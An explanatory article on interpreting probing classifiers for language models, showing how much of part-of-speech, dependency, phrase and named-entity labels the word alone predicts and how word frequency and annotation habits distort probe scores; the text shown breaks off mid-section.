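# How far linguistic labels are predictable from the word alone, and what that means for probing language models

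## Tags, words and probes

Probing is a method for finding out what a language model has learned about grammar. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words by training on large amounts of text. As it processes a sentence, it computes a long list of numbers for each word. Researchers train a small classifier to predict grammatical labels, such as "noun" or "subject", from those numbers. If the classifier does well on new sentences, they usually conclude that the model represents that aspect of grammar.

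Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces probing to two studies from 2015. It has since become one of the standard ways to study syntax in neural networks. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 papers on syntax in transformers, the network design behind nearly all current language models. Of the 147 probing studies whose outcomes they coded, 85% reported success in recovering syntactic information, though publication bias may have raised that rate.

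Most words have the same label almost every time they occur. A classifier that can identify a word from its vector, and has stored that word's usual label, will therefore score well even if the model has computed nothing about the sentence.

### What annotators mark

The labels come from treebanks, which are collections of sentences whose grammatical structure people have marked, either from scratch or by correcting a program's first attempt. A tag is the label an annotator gives to a word in the text, usually its part of speech.

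Many English experiments use the Penn Treebank, described in *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz, 1993). It contains over 4.5 million words of American English, with 36 tags for parts of speech and 12 more for punctuation and currency symbols. Annotators also bracketed over half of the text into phrases. Universal Dependencies is a newer, international project with a coarser scheme. *Universal Dependencies v2* (Nivre, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2020) sets out its 17 tags and 37 types of relation between words, a fixed set for all languages. The collection is still growing. The project's *Download UD treebanks* page lists 339 treebanks in 186 languages for November 2025, and the May 2026 release, *Universal Dependencies 2.18* (Zeman, 2026), contains about 2.3 million sentences.

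Part-of-speech tags sort words into classes. In the sentence "Anna gave the dog a walk", for example, "dog" is a noun. Phrase structure groups words into nested units, so the noun phrase "the dog" is inside the verb phrase "gave the dog a walk". Dependency labels link each word to the word it depends on and name the link, so "walk" is labelled as the object of "gave". Named-entity labels identify names and classify what they refer to, so "Anna" is labelled as a person. All of these labels except the phrases fit in a table.

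| Word | Penn tag | Universal Dependencies tag | Depends on | Relation | Named entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | NNP | PROPN (proper noun) | gave | nsubj (subject) | person |
| gave | VBD | VERB | none | root | |
| the | DT | DET (determiner) | dog | det | |
| dog | NN | NOUN | gave | iobj (indirect object) | |
| a | DT | DET | walk | det | |
| walk | NN | NOUN | gave | obj (object) | |

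Some corpora support several kinds of label. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) took tags, dependency labels and named entities from one English corpus, OntoNotes, using a program to convert its phrase structure into dependencies.

Early in the Penn Treebank project, Marcus and colleagues had four trained annotators tag some texts by hand and correct machine-made tags in others. Pairs of annotators disagreed on 7.2% of words when tagging by hand and 4.1% when correcting, although one text full of chemical and other formulas inflated the 4.1% figure. Probes on the same treebank reach about 97% accuracy. A half-point gap between two such scores may therefore partly reflect the annotators' habits as well as the models.

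### From word to vector

A word type is a distinct word form, such as "walk", counted once however often it occurs. A token is one occurrence of a word in running text. "The dog chased the other dog" has six tokens but four types, ignoring capitalization. Annotators tag each token, but any shortcut that uses the word alone must give every token of a type the same tag.

The models that recur in probing research are ELMo (2018), BERT and RoBERTa (both 2019), Pythia (2023) and Llama 3 (2024), all of them small or old by the standards of late 2026 but open to inspection. The transformers among them first cut text into subwords, which are whole words or pieces of words. An embedding layer looks up each subword in a table and returns a fixed vector, that is, a list of numbers. Further layers then recompute the vector one after another, each time mixing in information from other tokens. The vector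 that a model computes for a token at a given layer is the token's representation. A contextual representation is one that depends on the surrounding text as well as on the word. (Where a word spans several subwords, researchers either average their vectors or pick one, usually that of the first or last piece.)

RoBERTa-base has an embedding layer and twelve contextual layers. At the embedding layer, apart from position information, "walk" has the same vector in "Anna gave the dog a walk" as in "They walk home". At the next layer, the two vectors differ because one token follows "a" and the other follows "They". BERT and RoBERTa use the words on both sides of a token, while Pythia and Llama use only the words before it. Pythia's and Llama's representations of a word at the very start of a text therefore cannot reflect how the word is used in its sentence.

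Contextual representations still carry a lot of information about which word they represent. In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took English words that occur in two grammatical classes, such as "walk", and divided the variation among their representations into parts associated with the word, its class, the particular pairing of the two, and the context of each occurrence. Across six models, the word accounted for 19% to 38% of the variation and the class for 1% to 3%. These shares do not measure how easily a classifier can read each kind of information, since a property that accounts for little of the variation can still be easy to classify. They do suggest that a probe trained to predict a word's class will have access to plenty of information about which word it is.

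### From vector to tag

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict tags from a model's representations while the model itself stays fixed. The simplest kind is linear. For each possible tag *k* it has a list of weights *w*ₖ, as long as the representation *h*, and a constant *b*ₖ. It multiplies each number in the representation by the matching weight, adds up the results and adds the constant, which gives the tag a score:

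score(*k*) = *w*ₖ · *h* + *b*ₖ

The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one, and the probe predicts the most probable tag. Given the vector for "walk" in "Anna gave the dog a walk", a successful probe assigns "noun" a higher probability than any of the other 16 Universal Dependencies tags.

A multi-layer probe has one or more extra steps between the representation and the tag scores. It multiplies the representation by a matrix, sets every negative result to zero, and then computes the scores. This lets it learn combinations of features that a linear probe misses, but also gives it far more capacity to memorize facts about individual words. The smallest models that Houghton and colleagues examined have representations of 768 numbers. With 17 tags, a linear probe on such a model needs about 13,000 weights. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*,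 Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave their multi-layer probes 1,000 hidden units by default. A probe of that size with one hidden layer would need 785,000 weights.

Researchers disagree about whether to use linear or more complex probes. Belinkov recounts that some favour linear probes because a more complex classifier may infer features that the network does not use. Others argue for the most complex probe available because it gives the best estimate of how much information the representation contains. Neither kind of probe can show on its own that the model uses the information when it predicts words.

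Researchers split a treebank by sentence, fit the probe's weights on one part and report accuracy on another. Most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences, so the probe has normally been trained on examples of a word such as "dog" with its tag before being tested on it.

### Three routes to a correct tag

Graichen and colleagues state the inference behind most probing studies: if a classifier can recover the parts of speech of the input words from a layer, that layer encodes parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang questioned this inference, because a high score might equally mean that the probe itself had learned the task from its training data.

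In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) trained part-of-speech probes on two layers of Llama-3-8B. Accuracy was 0.92 at layer 30, near the top of the network, and already 0.88 at the embedding layer, where a word has the same vector in every sentence. Most of the correct tags therefore did not require an analysis of the sentence.

One possibility is that the probe tags a word correctly because it memorised the label for that word type in training. Suppose the training sentences contain "dog" two hundred times, always as a noun. The representation then only has to identify the word as "dog", because the probe has learned the link from "dog" to "noun" from the treebank and stores it in its own weights. The probe could have learned an arbitrary link in the same way, which is the idea behind control tasks with random labels.

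A probe can also tag a word correctly by using word-level category, which is information in the representation about the category the word usually has, regardless of the sentence. "Dog", "cat" and "horse" appear in similar contexts, so a model that learns from those contexts will tend to give them similar vectors. A probe that has learned what the vectors of nouns have in common can label "dog" correctly even if "dog" never occurred in its training data. In this case the model has already grouped the words by category. But the information is the same in every sentence, so for "walk" it can at most reflect that the word is often a verb and sometimes a noun.

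"Walk" is a noun in "Anna gave the dog a walk" and a verb in "They walk home", and only the neighbouring words show which it is. Even "dog" is occasionally a verb, as in "Debts dog the company". To label both uses of "walk" correctly, a probe needs in-context category, which is information in the representation about the category a word has in a particular sentence.

The table shows the tag each route would produce if "dog" is always a noun in the training sentences and "walk" is usually a verb.

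| Token | Correct tag | From a memorised label | From word-level category | From in-context category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" in "Anna gave the dog a walk" | noun | noun | noun | noun |
| "dog" in "Debts dog the company" | verb | noun | noun | verb |
| "walk" in "They walk home" | verb | verb | verb | verb |
| "walk" in "Anna gave the dog a walk" | noun | verb | verb | noun |
| "dog" as a noun, with "dog" absent from the probe's training data | noun | no label to recall | noun | noun |

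Every route gives the same tag for "dog" in Anna's sentence. Running text consists largely of such cases because ambiguity is "relatively rare", as Hewitt and colleagues put it, so a single accuracy figure cannot show which route the probe used. A word's category in context makes a visible difference only for ambiguous words, meaning word types that occur with more than one tag, and only when they don't have their usual tag. Words absent from the probe's training data test something different, because the probe has no label to recall for them and must get a correct answer another way.

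### Whether a word's usual category is syntax

Syntax is the part of grammar that concerns how words combine into phrases and sentences. A word's category in context is syntactic on almost any definition, because it depends on how the word combines with its neighbours. A label the probe has memorised does not count as syntax, because the probe learned it from the treebank and the model did not encode it.

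Researchers disagree about how to treat word-level category. Graichen and colleagues place parts of speech, together with "other lexical properties", among the phenomena of formal syntax. There is a good case for this, since knowing that "dog" is a noun means knowing that it can follow "the" and serve as a subject, and a language model learns this from plain text without seeing any tags. Hewitt and colleagues, by contrast, wanted to measure what a representation adds to a context-free word vector. On their measure, deeper layers get no credit for what the probe can already read from that vector, including the word's usual category.

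The main argument for subtracting what the word alone predicts is that identifying a word's category does not require processing a sentence. The two 2015 studies with which Belinkov begins the history of probing predicted syntactic properties from static word vectors, which represent each word with a single vector. Finding the same information inside a large model is therefore weak evidence that the model analyses the sentence it is given. This is a serious objection to claims that a model parses or that syntax emerges at a certain layer, but not to the more modest claim that the model has learned which words are nouns.

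How often a word alone determines its tag also depends on which tagset the probe has to predict, because treebank designers made different distinctions. Marcus and colleagues based the Penn tags on those of the Brown Corpus, an older collection whose annotators tended to give a word the same tag whatever its function. In the phrase "the one", Brown tags "one" as a number. The Penn annotators recorded function where they could, so they tagged "one" there as a noun, and they gave "both", which has a single tag in Brown, four different tags depending on its use. "Walk" has two tags under Universal Dependencies but three under Penn, which separates the infinitive in "to walk" from the present tense in "they walk". Other Penn tags depend less on context. Prepositions and subordinating conjunctions share a tag, for example, so "after" is tagged the same way in "after lunch" and "after we ate".

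## How much of a label the word alone predicts

To interpret a probe's score, we need to know how well the probe could have done by recognising words and ignoring their context. Researchers usually estimate this by building a tagger that labels each word without using the rest of the sentence.

### The majority-tag baseline

The majority-tag baseline is a tagger that gives every token the most frequent training tag of its word type. It involves no neural network, only a table of counts:

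1. Go through the training sentences and count *C*(*w*, *t*), the number of times word type *w* has tag *t*.
2. For each word type, store the tag with the highest count.
3. Give each test token the stored tag of its type.
4. If the type never occurred in the training sentences, give the token a fallback tag.

The stored tag for a word *w* is the *t* that maximises *C*(*w*, *t*). No method that uses only the word can score higher on the text that supplied the counts, because each word type gets the tag that is right most often. This is not guaranteed on new text, partly because of unseen words.

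The crudest way to label an unseen word is to call it a noun. A better way is to use its spelling, since a capitalised word is probably a name and a word ending in "-ed" is probably a past tense or participle. Manning and Schütze (1999), in *Foundations of Statistical Natural Language Processing*, describe how a model based on capitals, hyphens and word endings cut the error rate on unseen words from over 40% to under 20%.

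The effect on the total score depends on how many words are unseen. *Part-of-Speech Tagging from 97% to 100%* (Manning, 2011) uses a standard split of the Wall Street Journal articles in the Penn Treebank, where 3,649 of 129,654 test tokens (2.8%) are unseen. Raising accuracy on those tokens by 20 points would raise overall accuracy by about half a point. The effect is larger when the training and test texts come from different sources, and technical writing can contain a very high share of unseen words.

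### A worked example

Take a text of 100 tokens that contains only four word types.

| Word type | Determiner | Noun | Verb | Tokens | Correct under the majority-tag baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| dog | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| see | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| walk | 0 | 12 | 8 | 20 | 12 |
| Total | 40 | 32 | 28 | 100 | 92 |

A tagger that ignored the word and always guessed the most common tag, determiner, would score 40%. The majority-tag baseline, which guesses each word's most common tag, scores 92%. Its only errors are the eight uses of "walk" as a verb.

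Suppose a probe scores 97% on the same text. Next to the 40% guess, it has removed 57 of 60 errors, or 95%. Next to the majority-tag baseline, it has removed 5 of 8, or 62.5%. For a probe with accuracy *A* and a baseline with accuracy *B*, both in per cent, the share of errors removed is:

(*A* − *B*) / (100 − *B*)

The comparison with 92% is the relevant one for any claim that the model represents a word's category in context, because memorised labels alone would reach 92%. Measuring a gain as a share of the remaining errors can also make a small gain look larger. Bondielli and colleagues' probes on Llama-3-8B gained only four points between the embedding layer and layer 30, but that cut the errors by a third.

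The 62.5% is a net figure. A probe that corrected seven of the verb uses of "walk" but mistagged two tokens of "dog" would also score 97%. Similarly, a probe that only matches the baseline has not necessarily memorised anything, since its errors may fall on different tokens from the baseline's. Checking this requires comparing the two token by token.

### How much uncertainty the word removes

Accuracy depends only on whether the best guess is right. Entropy measures how uncertain the tag is in the first place. Its unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If tag *t* has probability *p*(*t*), the entropy of the tags is:

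H(T) = −Σ *p*(*t*) log₂ *p*(*t*)

In the example, the three tags have probabilities of 0.40, 0.32 and 0.28, so H(T) = 0.53 + 0.53 + 0.51 = 1.57 bits.

Conditional entropy, written H(T|W), is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the word. To compute it, take the entropy of the tags within each word type and weight it by that type's share of the tokens:

H(T|W) = Σ *p*(*w*) H(T|W = *w*)

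"The", "dog" and "see" add no uncertainty, since each has only one tag. "Walk" is a noun with probability 0.6 and a verb with probability 0.4, so its tag has an entropy of 0.97 bits. It makes up a fifth of the text, so H(T|W) = 0.2 × 0.97 = 0.19 bits. Knowing the word therefore reduces the uncertainty about the tag from 1.57 bits to 0.19, or by about 88%.

Entropy can reflect ambiguity that the accuracy of the best guess does not. Suppose the eight verb uses of "walk" are four infinitives and four present-tense forms, which have separate Penn tags. The majority-tag baseline still gets 12 of the 20 tokens right, but the entropy of their tags rises from 0.97 bits to 1.37. Researchers working on word-only baselines have estimated such entropies for eleven languages.

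### Figures from real corpora

The best-known early count is in DeRose's *Grammatical Category Disambiguation by Statistical Optimization* (1988), which used the Brown Corpus of about a million words. About 11.5% of word types were reported as ambiguous, though the paper's table lists 4,100 ambiguous words out of 39,440, which is 10.4%. Over 40% of tokens were ambiguous, a much larger share because many of the most common words are ambiguous.

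Jurafsky and Martin's standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), gives newer counts for two corpora annotated with a 45-tag version of the Penn tagset.

| Corpus and tagset | Source | Ambiguous word types | Ambiguous tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown, Brown tags | DeRose | 11.5% | over 40% |
| Brown, Penn tags | Jurafsky and Martin | 15% | 67% |
| Wall Street Journal, Penn tags | Jurafsky and Martin | 14% | 55% |

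These figures are consistent with the claim that most words nearly always have the same label, because a word counts as ambiguous even if all but one of its labels are rare. A tagger that ignores the sentence therefore doesn't fail often, even though more than half of all tokens belong to ambiguous types. "Time" and "so" both count as ambiguous. In the Brown Corpus "time" is a noun 1,901 times and a verb 16 times, so calling it a noun is right 99% of the time. "So" is much harder to predict. DeRose counted 932 uses as a qualifier (as in "so big"), 479 as a subordinating conjunction and one as an interjection, so its most common tag is right only 66% of the time.

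The baseline's accuracy is accordingly high. Manning and Schütze report that Charniak and colleagues (1993), in *Equations for Part-of-Speech Tagging*, showed that a tagger giving each word its most common tag gets about 90% right. Manning and Schütze add that the conditions were favourable, because the dictionary of usual tags came from the Brown Corpus, the same text being tagged, and had taken years of hand correction to compile. An earlier program that lacked such a dictionary and relied mainly on rules about neighbouring words had tagged only 77% of the Brown Corpus correctly.

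According to Jurafsky and Martin, the majority-tag baseline is about 92% accurate on Wall Street Journal articles that the tagger had not seen. They count 55 of every 100 tokens as ambiguous. Even if all 8 errors per 100 tokens fell on ambiguous tokens, the baseline would still tag roughly 85% of those correctly.

The first version of DeRose's own tagger used a list of the tags each word can take and a table of how often one tag follows another, but ignored how often each word takes each of its tags. It averaged 92–93% accuracy, and adding those frequencies raised this to 95–97%. A tagger that uses either a word's neighbours or its usual tag can reach 90% or a little above, and adding the other gains only a few points, so the two carry much of the same information. These scores are somewhat inflated, because DeRose took the statistics from the same corpus that the program tagged.

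### Why 97% flatters

Good part-of-speech taggers for English reach about 97% accuracy on Wall Street Journal text, and textbooks give about the same figure for people. Manning argued that this figure makes the task look closer to solved than it is, because it counts each token separately, including punctuation marks and other tokens that can only have one tag. Manning suggested counting fully correct sentences instead, because one wrong tag can cause errors when a program later parses the sentence. Taggers with 97.3% accuracy on tokens got only about 56% of sentences entirely right.

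Counting fully correct sentences also makes the distance from the baseline easier to see. Manning's test sentences average about 24 tokens. If errors were independent, a tagger with 92% accuracy would get every tag right in about 14% of sentences of that length. The gap of five points in token accuracy then corresponds to a gap between roughly 14% and 56% in sentence accuracy.

An average over all tokens also hides large differences between tags. Manning and Schütze reproduce the results of a 1995 tagger that was right on 99.4% of determiners but only 61.5% of particles, such as "up" in "he ran up a bill". It tagged a quarter of the particles as prepositions. Every English particle is a word that can also be a preposition, so the tagger had to use the rest of the sentence to tell them apart. Determiners are mostly easy to recognise from the word alone. A probe with the same accuracy on both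 tags as this tagger could still have a high average, because determiners are much more common than particles.

### What moves the baseline

A baseline of 92% is specific to one tagset, language and group of annotators. A probe with 97% accuracy on another treebank may have a much lower or higher baseline to beat.

The tagset has the most predictable effect. On the text that supplied the counts, merging two tags can never lower the baseline, and splitting a tag can never raise it. How much a split lowers the baseline depends on whether it separates different words or different uses of the same word. Manning and Schütze list a tag reserved for the word "is", which makes the tagset larger but tagging no harder, because the word alone determines the tag. Splitting infinitives from present-tense verbs can lower the baseline, because it divides the uses of nearly every English verb. Suppose that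 in the 100-token example, 11 tokens of "see" are infinitives and 9 are present tense, and the verb uses of "walk" divide four and four. The baseline then falls from 92% to 83%.

The number of tags is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. The Brown Corpus has more ambiguous tokens under the Penn tags than under its own larger tagset, as the counts above show. This may be partly because the Penn annotators took more account of a word's function in the sentence. Annotation errors may also contribute, because one wrong tag is enough to make a whole word type ambiguous. Dickinson (2007), in *Determining Ambiguity Classes for Part-of-Speech Tagging*, found that "the" has six different tags in the Wall Street Journal training text, five of them errors. The most common word form in the Brown Corpus accounts for 6.9% of its tokens. A single annotation error on that word would make all of those tokens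 count as ambiguous, but the majority-tag baseline would get only one more token wrong. Accuracy and conditional entropy are therefore much more robust measures than the share of ambiguous tokens.

Treebanks also miss ambiguity that exists in the language. Dickinson took 100 word types from the same training text and listed by hand every tag each could have. For 51 of them, at least one of those tags never occurred with the word in the corpus. A word that occurs only once always looks unambiguous, so H(T|W) computed from raw counts is too low.

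Inconsistent annotation lowers the scores of both the baseline and the probe. The Penn annotators tagged expressions such as "the '30s" as numbers about as often as plural nouns. The baseline gets roughly half of these right, and a probe with access to the whole sentence can do little better, because the sentence didn't affect which tag the annotator picked. Of the 114 uses of "worth" that Manning counted, 65 are tagged as adjectives, 39 as nouns and 10 as prepositions. Some of this variation is legitimate, since "worth" is a noun in "net worth". But the choice between adjective and preposition in phrases such as "worth it" mostly reflects changing instructions and annotators' habits. One researcher found that, for words such as "about", the annotator's name was among the best predictors of the tag.

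Manning examined 100 errors by a good tagger and judged that in 28% of them the annotators had followed no consistent standard, and that in another 15.5% the treebank's tag was wrong. If probes make similar errors, a probe at 97% is closer to the attainable maximum than it appears, and the 62.5% in the worked example would understate the share of avoidable errors it had removed. Manning also wrote about two hundred rules to repair the treebank. With both training and test tags repaired, token accuracy rose from 97.28% to 97.75%, and sentence accuracy from 56.8% to 62.7%. Repairing only the training tags lowered the score slightly, because the test tags still contained the old inconsistencies.

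Consistency can also inflate the baseline. As Manning notes, annotators could achieve perfect consistency by giving every token of a word type the same tag. The majority-tag baseline would then score 100% on familiar words, and the tags would hold no information about sentences. Real treebanks are far from this extreme, but the Penn annotators corrected the output of a program, and Manning suspects that they left some of its errors uncorrected. Where the program wrongly gave a word its usual tag and the error remained, the baseline scores higher than it should.

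Languages differ in how much grammar they mark on the word itself. Manning and Schütze point out that English word order reveals a good deal about a word's category, whereas many languages with freer word order have richer endings that provide some of the same information. Shay Cohen's lecture slides, *Part-of-Speech Tagging*, compare five languages.

| Language | Ambiguous word types | Ambiguous tokens |
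|---|---|---|
| English | 13.2% | 56.2% |
| Japanese | 7.6% | 50.2% |
| Turkish | 2.5% | 35.2% |
| Greek | under 1% | 19.14% |
| Czech | under 1% | 14.5% |

If only 14.5% of Czech tokens are ambiguous, a majority-tag baseline can mislabel at most 14.5% of the tokens in the text that supplied its counts, and usually far fewer. Comparisons between languages are rough because their tagsets encode different distinctions. Words in a language with many endings also have many forms, so more of the forms in the test sentences will be missing from the training sentences. A Czech baseline may therefore lose on unseen words some of the accuracy it gains on familiar ones.

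### Names

Many names can be labelled just by recognising familiar ones, although how many depends heavily on the text. This weakens the case for names as a safer test than parts of speech, which is that new names appear all the time and old ones can be ambiguous. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of "Washington", which can be a person, a sports team, a city or a government.

Accuracy per token is an especially poor measure here, because most words are not part of a name. In several of the corpora that Augenstein, Derczynski and Bontcheva (2017), in *Generalisation in Named Entity Recognition*, examined, names make up 6% of tokens or less. A program that never found a single name would be right on at least 94% of tokens in those texts. Researchers therefore usually report F1, which combines precision (the share of the program's names that are correct) with recall (the share of the real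 names that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Palmer and Day (1997), in *A Statistical Profile of the Named Entity Task*, asked how well a program could do by memorising the names in its training text. They took newspaper and news-agency articles in six languages, set aside about 450 names from each language for testing, and counted how many of those also occurred in the remaining text. The corpora were small, with 1,493 to 3,605 names each.

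| Language | All test names already in training | Locations | Organisations | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 73.2% | 87.1% | 46.9% | 42.6% |
| Portuguese | 61.3% | 57.4% | 56.4% | 47.9% |
| Japanese | 59.2% | 72.7% | 56.2% | 37.5% |
| Spanish | 48.1% | 71.4% | 49.8% | 13.7% |
| French | 23.6% | 45.9% | 13.4% | 11.2% |
| English | 21.2% | 42.7% | 17.7% | 13.3% |

In every language, place names recur more than people's names. Three common Chinese words for China made up a fifth of the place names in the Chinese corpus. The differences between languages probably come as much from the choice of articles as from the languages themselves. The Chinese articles were very uniform, while the French ones came from a single issue of *Le Monde* and ranged from world politics to Paris fashion.

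Palmer and Day then estimated the recall any system should reach on the full task, which also included dates, times, percentages and sums of money. They assumed that a few simple patterns would catch 95% of the dates and numbers, and that a memorised list would catch the names that recur. The estimates ran from 34.5% for French to 71.8% for Chinese, with English at 38.4%. They ignored false alarms, such as labelling "Apple" as a company where it means the fruit. A recall of 75% would thus be a much greater achievement on the French corpus, where it is 40.5 points above the estimate, than on the Chinese one, where it is 3.2 points above.

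Augenstein and colleagues ran a larger study on English text, including newswire, broadcasts, telephone conversations, weblogs and tweets. Their memorisation baseline is the majority-tag baseline adapted to names. It stores each sequence of words that occurs as a name, with its most frequent label. When two stored names overlap, as "New York" and "New York City" do, it picks the longer one. They compared this baseline with three trained systems, which they also scored separately on names that occurred in the training text (seen names) and names that did not (unseen names).

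The share of unseen names ranged from 35% in one newswire corpus to 93% in a small Twitter corpus. When training and test text came from the same corpus, the average F1 was 76.7 on seen names and 53.8 on unseen ones, a gap of 23 points. The paper's conclusion gives a gap of about 17 points, while its figures for individual systems range from about 22 to 36. When systems trained on newswire were tested on other corpora, the scores were 56.1 on seen names and 47.7 on unseen ones. The advantage of seen names was much smaller there, perhaps because the same name may have a different label, or appear among different words, in another kind of text.

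The trained systems also tended to do worse on the corpora where the memorisation baseline did worse. Augenstein and colleagues concluded that memorisation, or something like it, accounts for a large part of the systems' performance. The correlation alone is weak evidence for this, because a corpus that repeatedly mentions the same few people and places might be easy for any method, including one that analyses sentences. The gap between seen and unseen names is better evidence, although unseen names also tend to be rarer and may occur in more difficult sentences.

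Of the three systems, SENNA had the smallest gap. It used word vectors learned from unlabelled text, so it could use word-level category for unfamiliar names. Success on unseen names therefore does not show that a system has analysed the sentence. Systems can also rely on spelling, including capitalisation. One system trained on capitalised newswire names scored an F1 of zero on a broadcast news corpus where all the names were in lower case.

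These systems are older than BERT, but the problem also affects probes because it lies in the corpora. The study included OntoNotes, the source of the named entities in Hewitt and colleagues' experiments, and its newswire portion had a comparatively low share of names unseen in training. If a probe is trained and tested on such text, many of the test names will also be in its training data. Reporting F1 separately for seen and unseen names would show how much the probe's score depends on this overlap.

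### Grammatical relations

Dependency labels are harder to predict from the word alone than part-of-speech tags, because many of them describe a word's role in a particular sentence. "The" is nearly always a determiner attached to a noun, so its relation is as predictable as its part of speech. "Dog" is nearly always a noun, but it may be the subject of one sentence and the object of the next, and the majority-tag baseline gives it the same relation in both.

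The same 100 tokens can illustrate the difference. Suppose their relations are as follows, with the less common relations grouped into one label.

| Word type | Determiner | Subject | Object | Root | Other | Correct under the majority-tag baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| dog | 0 | 11 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 11 |
| see | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 6 | 14 |
| walk | 0 | 2 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
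| Total | 40 | 13 | 16 | 19 | 12 | 74 |

The baseline falls to 74%, and more than half of its correct predictions come from the word "the". The next table compares these relations with the two sets of part-of-speech tags used earlier.

| Labels for the same 100 tokens | Majority-tag baseline | Entropy of the labels | Entropy left when the word is known | Share of information from the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
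| Determiner, noun, verb | 92% | 1.57 bits | 0.19 bits | 88% |
| Same, with infinitive and present tense separate | 83% | 1.85 bits | 0.47 bits | 74% |
| Grammatical relations | 74% | 2.16 bits | 0.81 bits | 63% |

A probe that scored 90% on these relations would remove 16 of the baseline's 26 errors per 100, or about 62%. A 97% score on the simple part-of-speech tags removes nearly the same share. The lower raw score on relations therefore does not by itself show that the model represents them less well than parts of speech.

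The proportions in the example are invented, but real labels that depend on a word's surroundings show the same trend. For supertags, which record in detail how a word combines with its neighbours, a published majority-tag baseline reaches only 71.6%.

Some words reveal their grammatical relation. In English, "he" is usually a subject and "him" usually is not, because pronouns have kept different forms for the two roles. In languages that mark case on nouns, much of the vocabulary has such forms, so a word-only tagger should predict subjects and objects better there than in English.

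How much word identity predicts also depends on the probe's input. The majority-tag baseline can predict a word's relation but not which word it depends on, because that word's position varies between sentences. Some probes receive the vectors of both linked words and predict the relation between them, so they can use the identity of both. The relation is almost certain for "the" with "dog" and for "quickly" with "ran", but "dog" could be the subject or the object of "see". The right baseline for such a probe is a table of word pairs with their usual relations, which will be stronger than a table of single words but have many more gaps.

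### Phrases

A phrase label belongs to a span of several words, so there is no single word type whose usual label we can look up. But the first word and the head are both strong clues to the label. A phrase that starts with "in" is usually a prepositional phrase, and a short one that starts with "the" is usually a noun phrase. The head is the word that determines what kind of phrase it is, such as "dog" in "the big dog". Phrases are mostly named after their head's part of speech, so a probe that can recognise the head as a noun can label the phrase a noun phrase without working out how its words fit together.

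The Penn annotators had marked phrases more carefully than parts of speech, and a phrase's category often determines what the tags inside it should be. Manning therefore made many of his repairs to the treebank by matching a pattern in the phrase structure and changing the tag of a word within it.

The first word of a span does not always predict its label. "That" begins a noun phrase in "that flight" but a clause in "that your flight was earlier". The first word also stays the same when a span grows from a noun phrase, such as "the dog", into a sentence, such as "the dog barked". A baseline that also used the span's length would separate many of these cases without analyzing the grammar.

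Even a phrase's head word does not always determine the phrase's label, sometimes only because annotators disagreed. Among the uses of "worth" that Manning examined, the word was tagged as an adjective or preposition and headed a phrase labelled as an adjective phrase in 56 cases and as a prepositional phrase in 15. Annotators gave "worth it" both labels. Always guessing "adjective phrase" for these 71 cases would be right 79% of the time, and a probe that did better would have learned something about the annotators.

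## How word frequency distorts the score

A few words make up much of any text, while most words are rare. Frequent words count more in a probe's average accuracy and give it more training examples. A word's frequency is also related to how ambiguous it tends to be and which tag it is likely to have, and both affect the probe's accuracy.

### Common words dominate the average

Researchers usually average accuracy over tokens. If *a*(*w*) is the probe's accuracy on word type *w*, and *p*(*w*) is that type's share of the tokens, then:

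token-weighted accuracy = Σ *p*(*w*) *a*(*w*)

Type-weighted accuracy instead gives each of the *V* word types in the test text the same weight:

type-weighted accuracy = (1/*V*) Σ *a*(*w*)

Suppose "the" makes up 60 tokens of a 100-token text, and 40 other words occur once each. A probe that always tags "the" correctly but gets only half of the other words right scores 80% by token and 51% by type (21 of 41).

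Real text is less extreme. In *Robust Multilingual Part-of-Speech Tagging via Adversarial Training*, Yasunaga, Kasai and Radev (2017) trained a neural tagger on Wall Street Journal articles and reported its accuracy on test words grouped by how often they appeared in the training data. Their model is a full tagger, not a probe, but its overall accuracy is close to that of probes on the same treebank.

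| Occurrences in training | Test tokens | Share of tokens | Accuracy | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,240 | 2.5% | 92.25% | 8% |
| 1–10 | 7,687 | 5.9% | 95.36% | 11% |
| 10–100 | 20,908 | 16.1% | 96.03% | 26% |
| Over 100 | 97,819 | 75.4% | 98.19% | 55% |
| All | 129,654 | 100% | 97.53% | 100% |

Three quarters of the test tokens belong to words with over 100 training examples. The tagger would have scored about 95.2% even if it had got every unseen word wrong.

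A large improvement on rare words can have almost no effect on overall accuracy. Plank, Søgaard and Goldberg (2016), in *Multilingual Part-of-Speech Tagging with Bidirectional Long Short-Term Memory Models*, trained a tagger for 22 languages to predict each word's log frequency as well as its tag. Average accuracy on unseen words rose from 83.5% to 88.0%, but overall accuracy rose only from 96.50% to 96.52%. Small losses on familiar words probably offset part of the gain.

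### Common words are more often ambiguous

In the Wall Street Journal counts given earlier, 14% of word types are ambiguous, but they account for 55% of tokens. In a text of 1,000 tokens and 100 types with the same proportions, 14 ambiguous types would make up 550 tokens, or about 39 each, and the other 86 types would make up 450, or about 5 each. The average ambiguous type is about 7.5 times as common as the average unambiguous one.

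Some of this difference is real, since common words such as "so" and "that" have several grammatical functions. But ambiguity is also easier to observe in a common word. If a word has its second tag 2% of the time, that tag has an 18% chance of appearing at least once in 10 occurrences, and a chance of over 99.9% in 500.

Common words dominate the average, but they also include many of the cases where a memorised label can be wrong, which partly offsets their advantage.

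### Frequency predicts the tag

English has few determiners and prepositions, many of them very common, and a huge number of nouns, most of them rare. Gong, He and colleagues (2018), in *FRAGE*, counted the most frequent 20% of a vocabulary as common and the rest as rare. In both corpora they examined, more than half of the rare words were nouns. Nouns make up a much smaller share of running text, at 26% of tokens in the nine-language data of *An Investigation of the Interactions Between Pre-Trained Word Embeddings* (2018).

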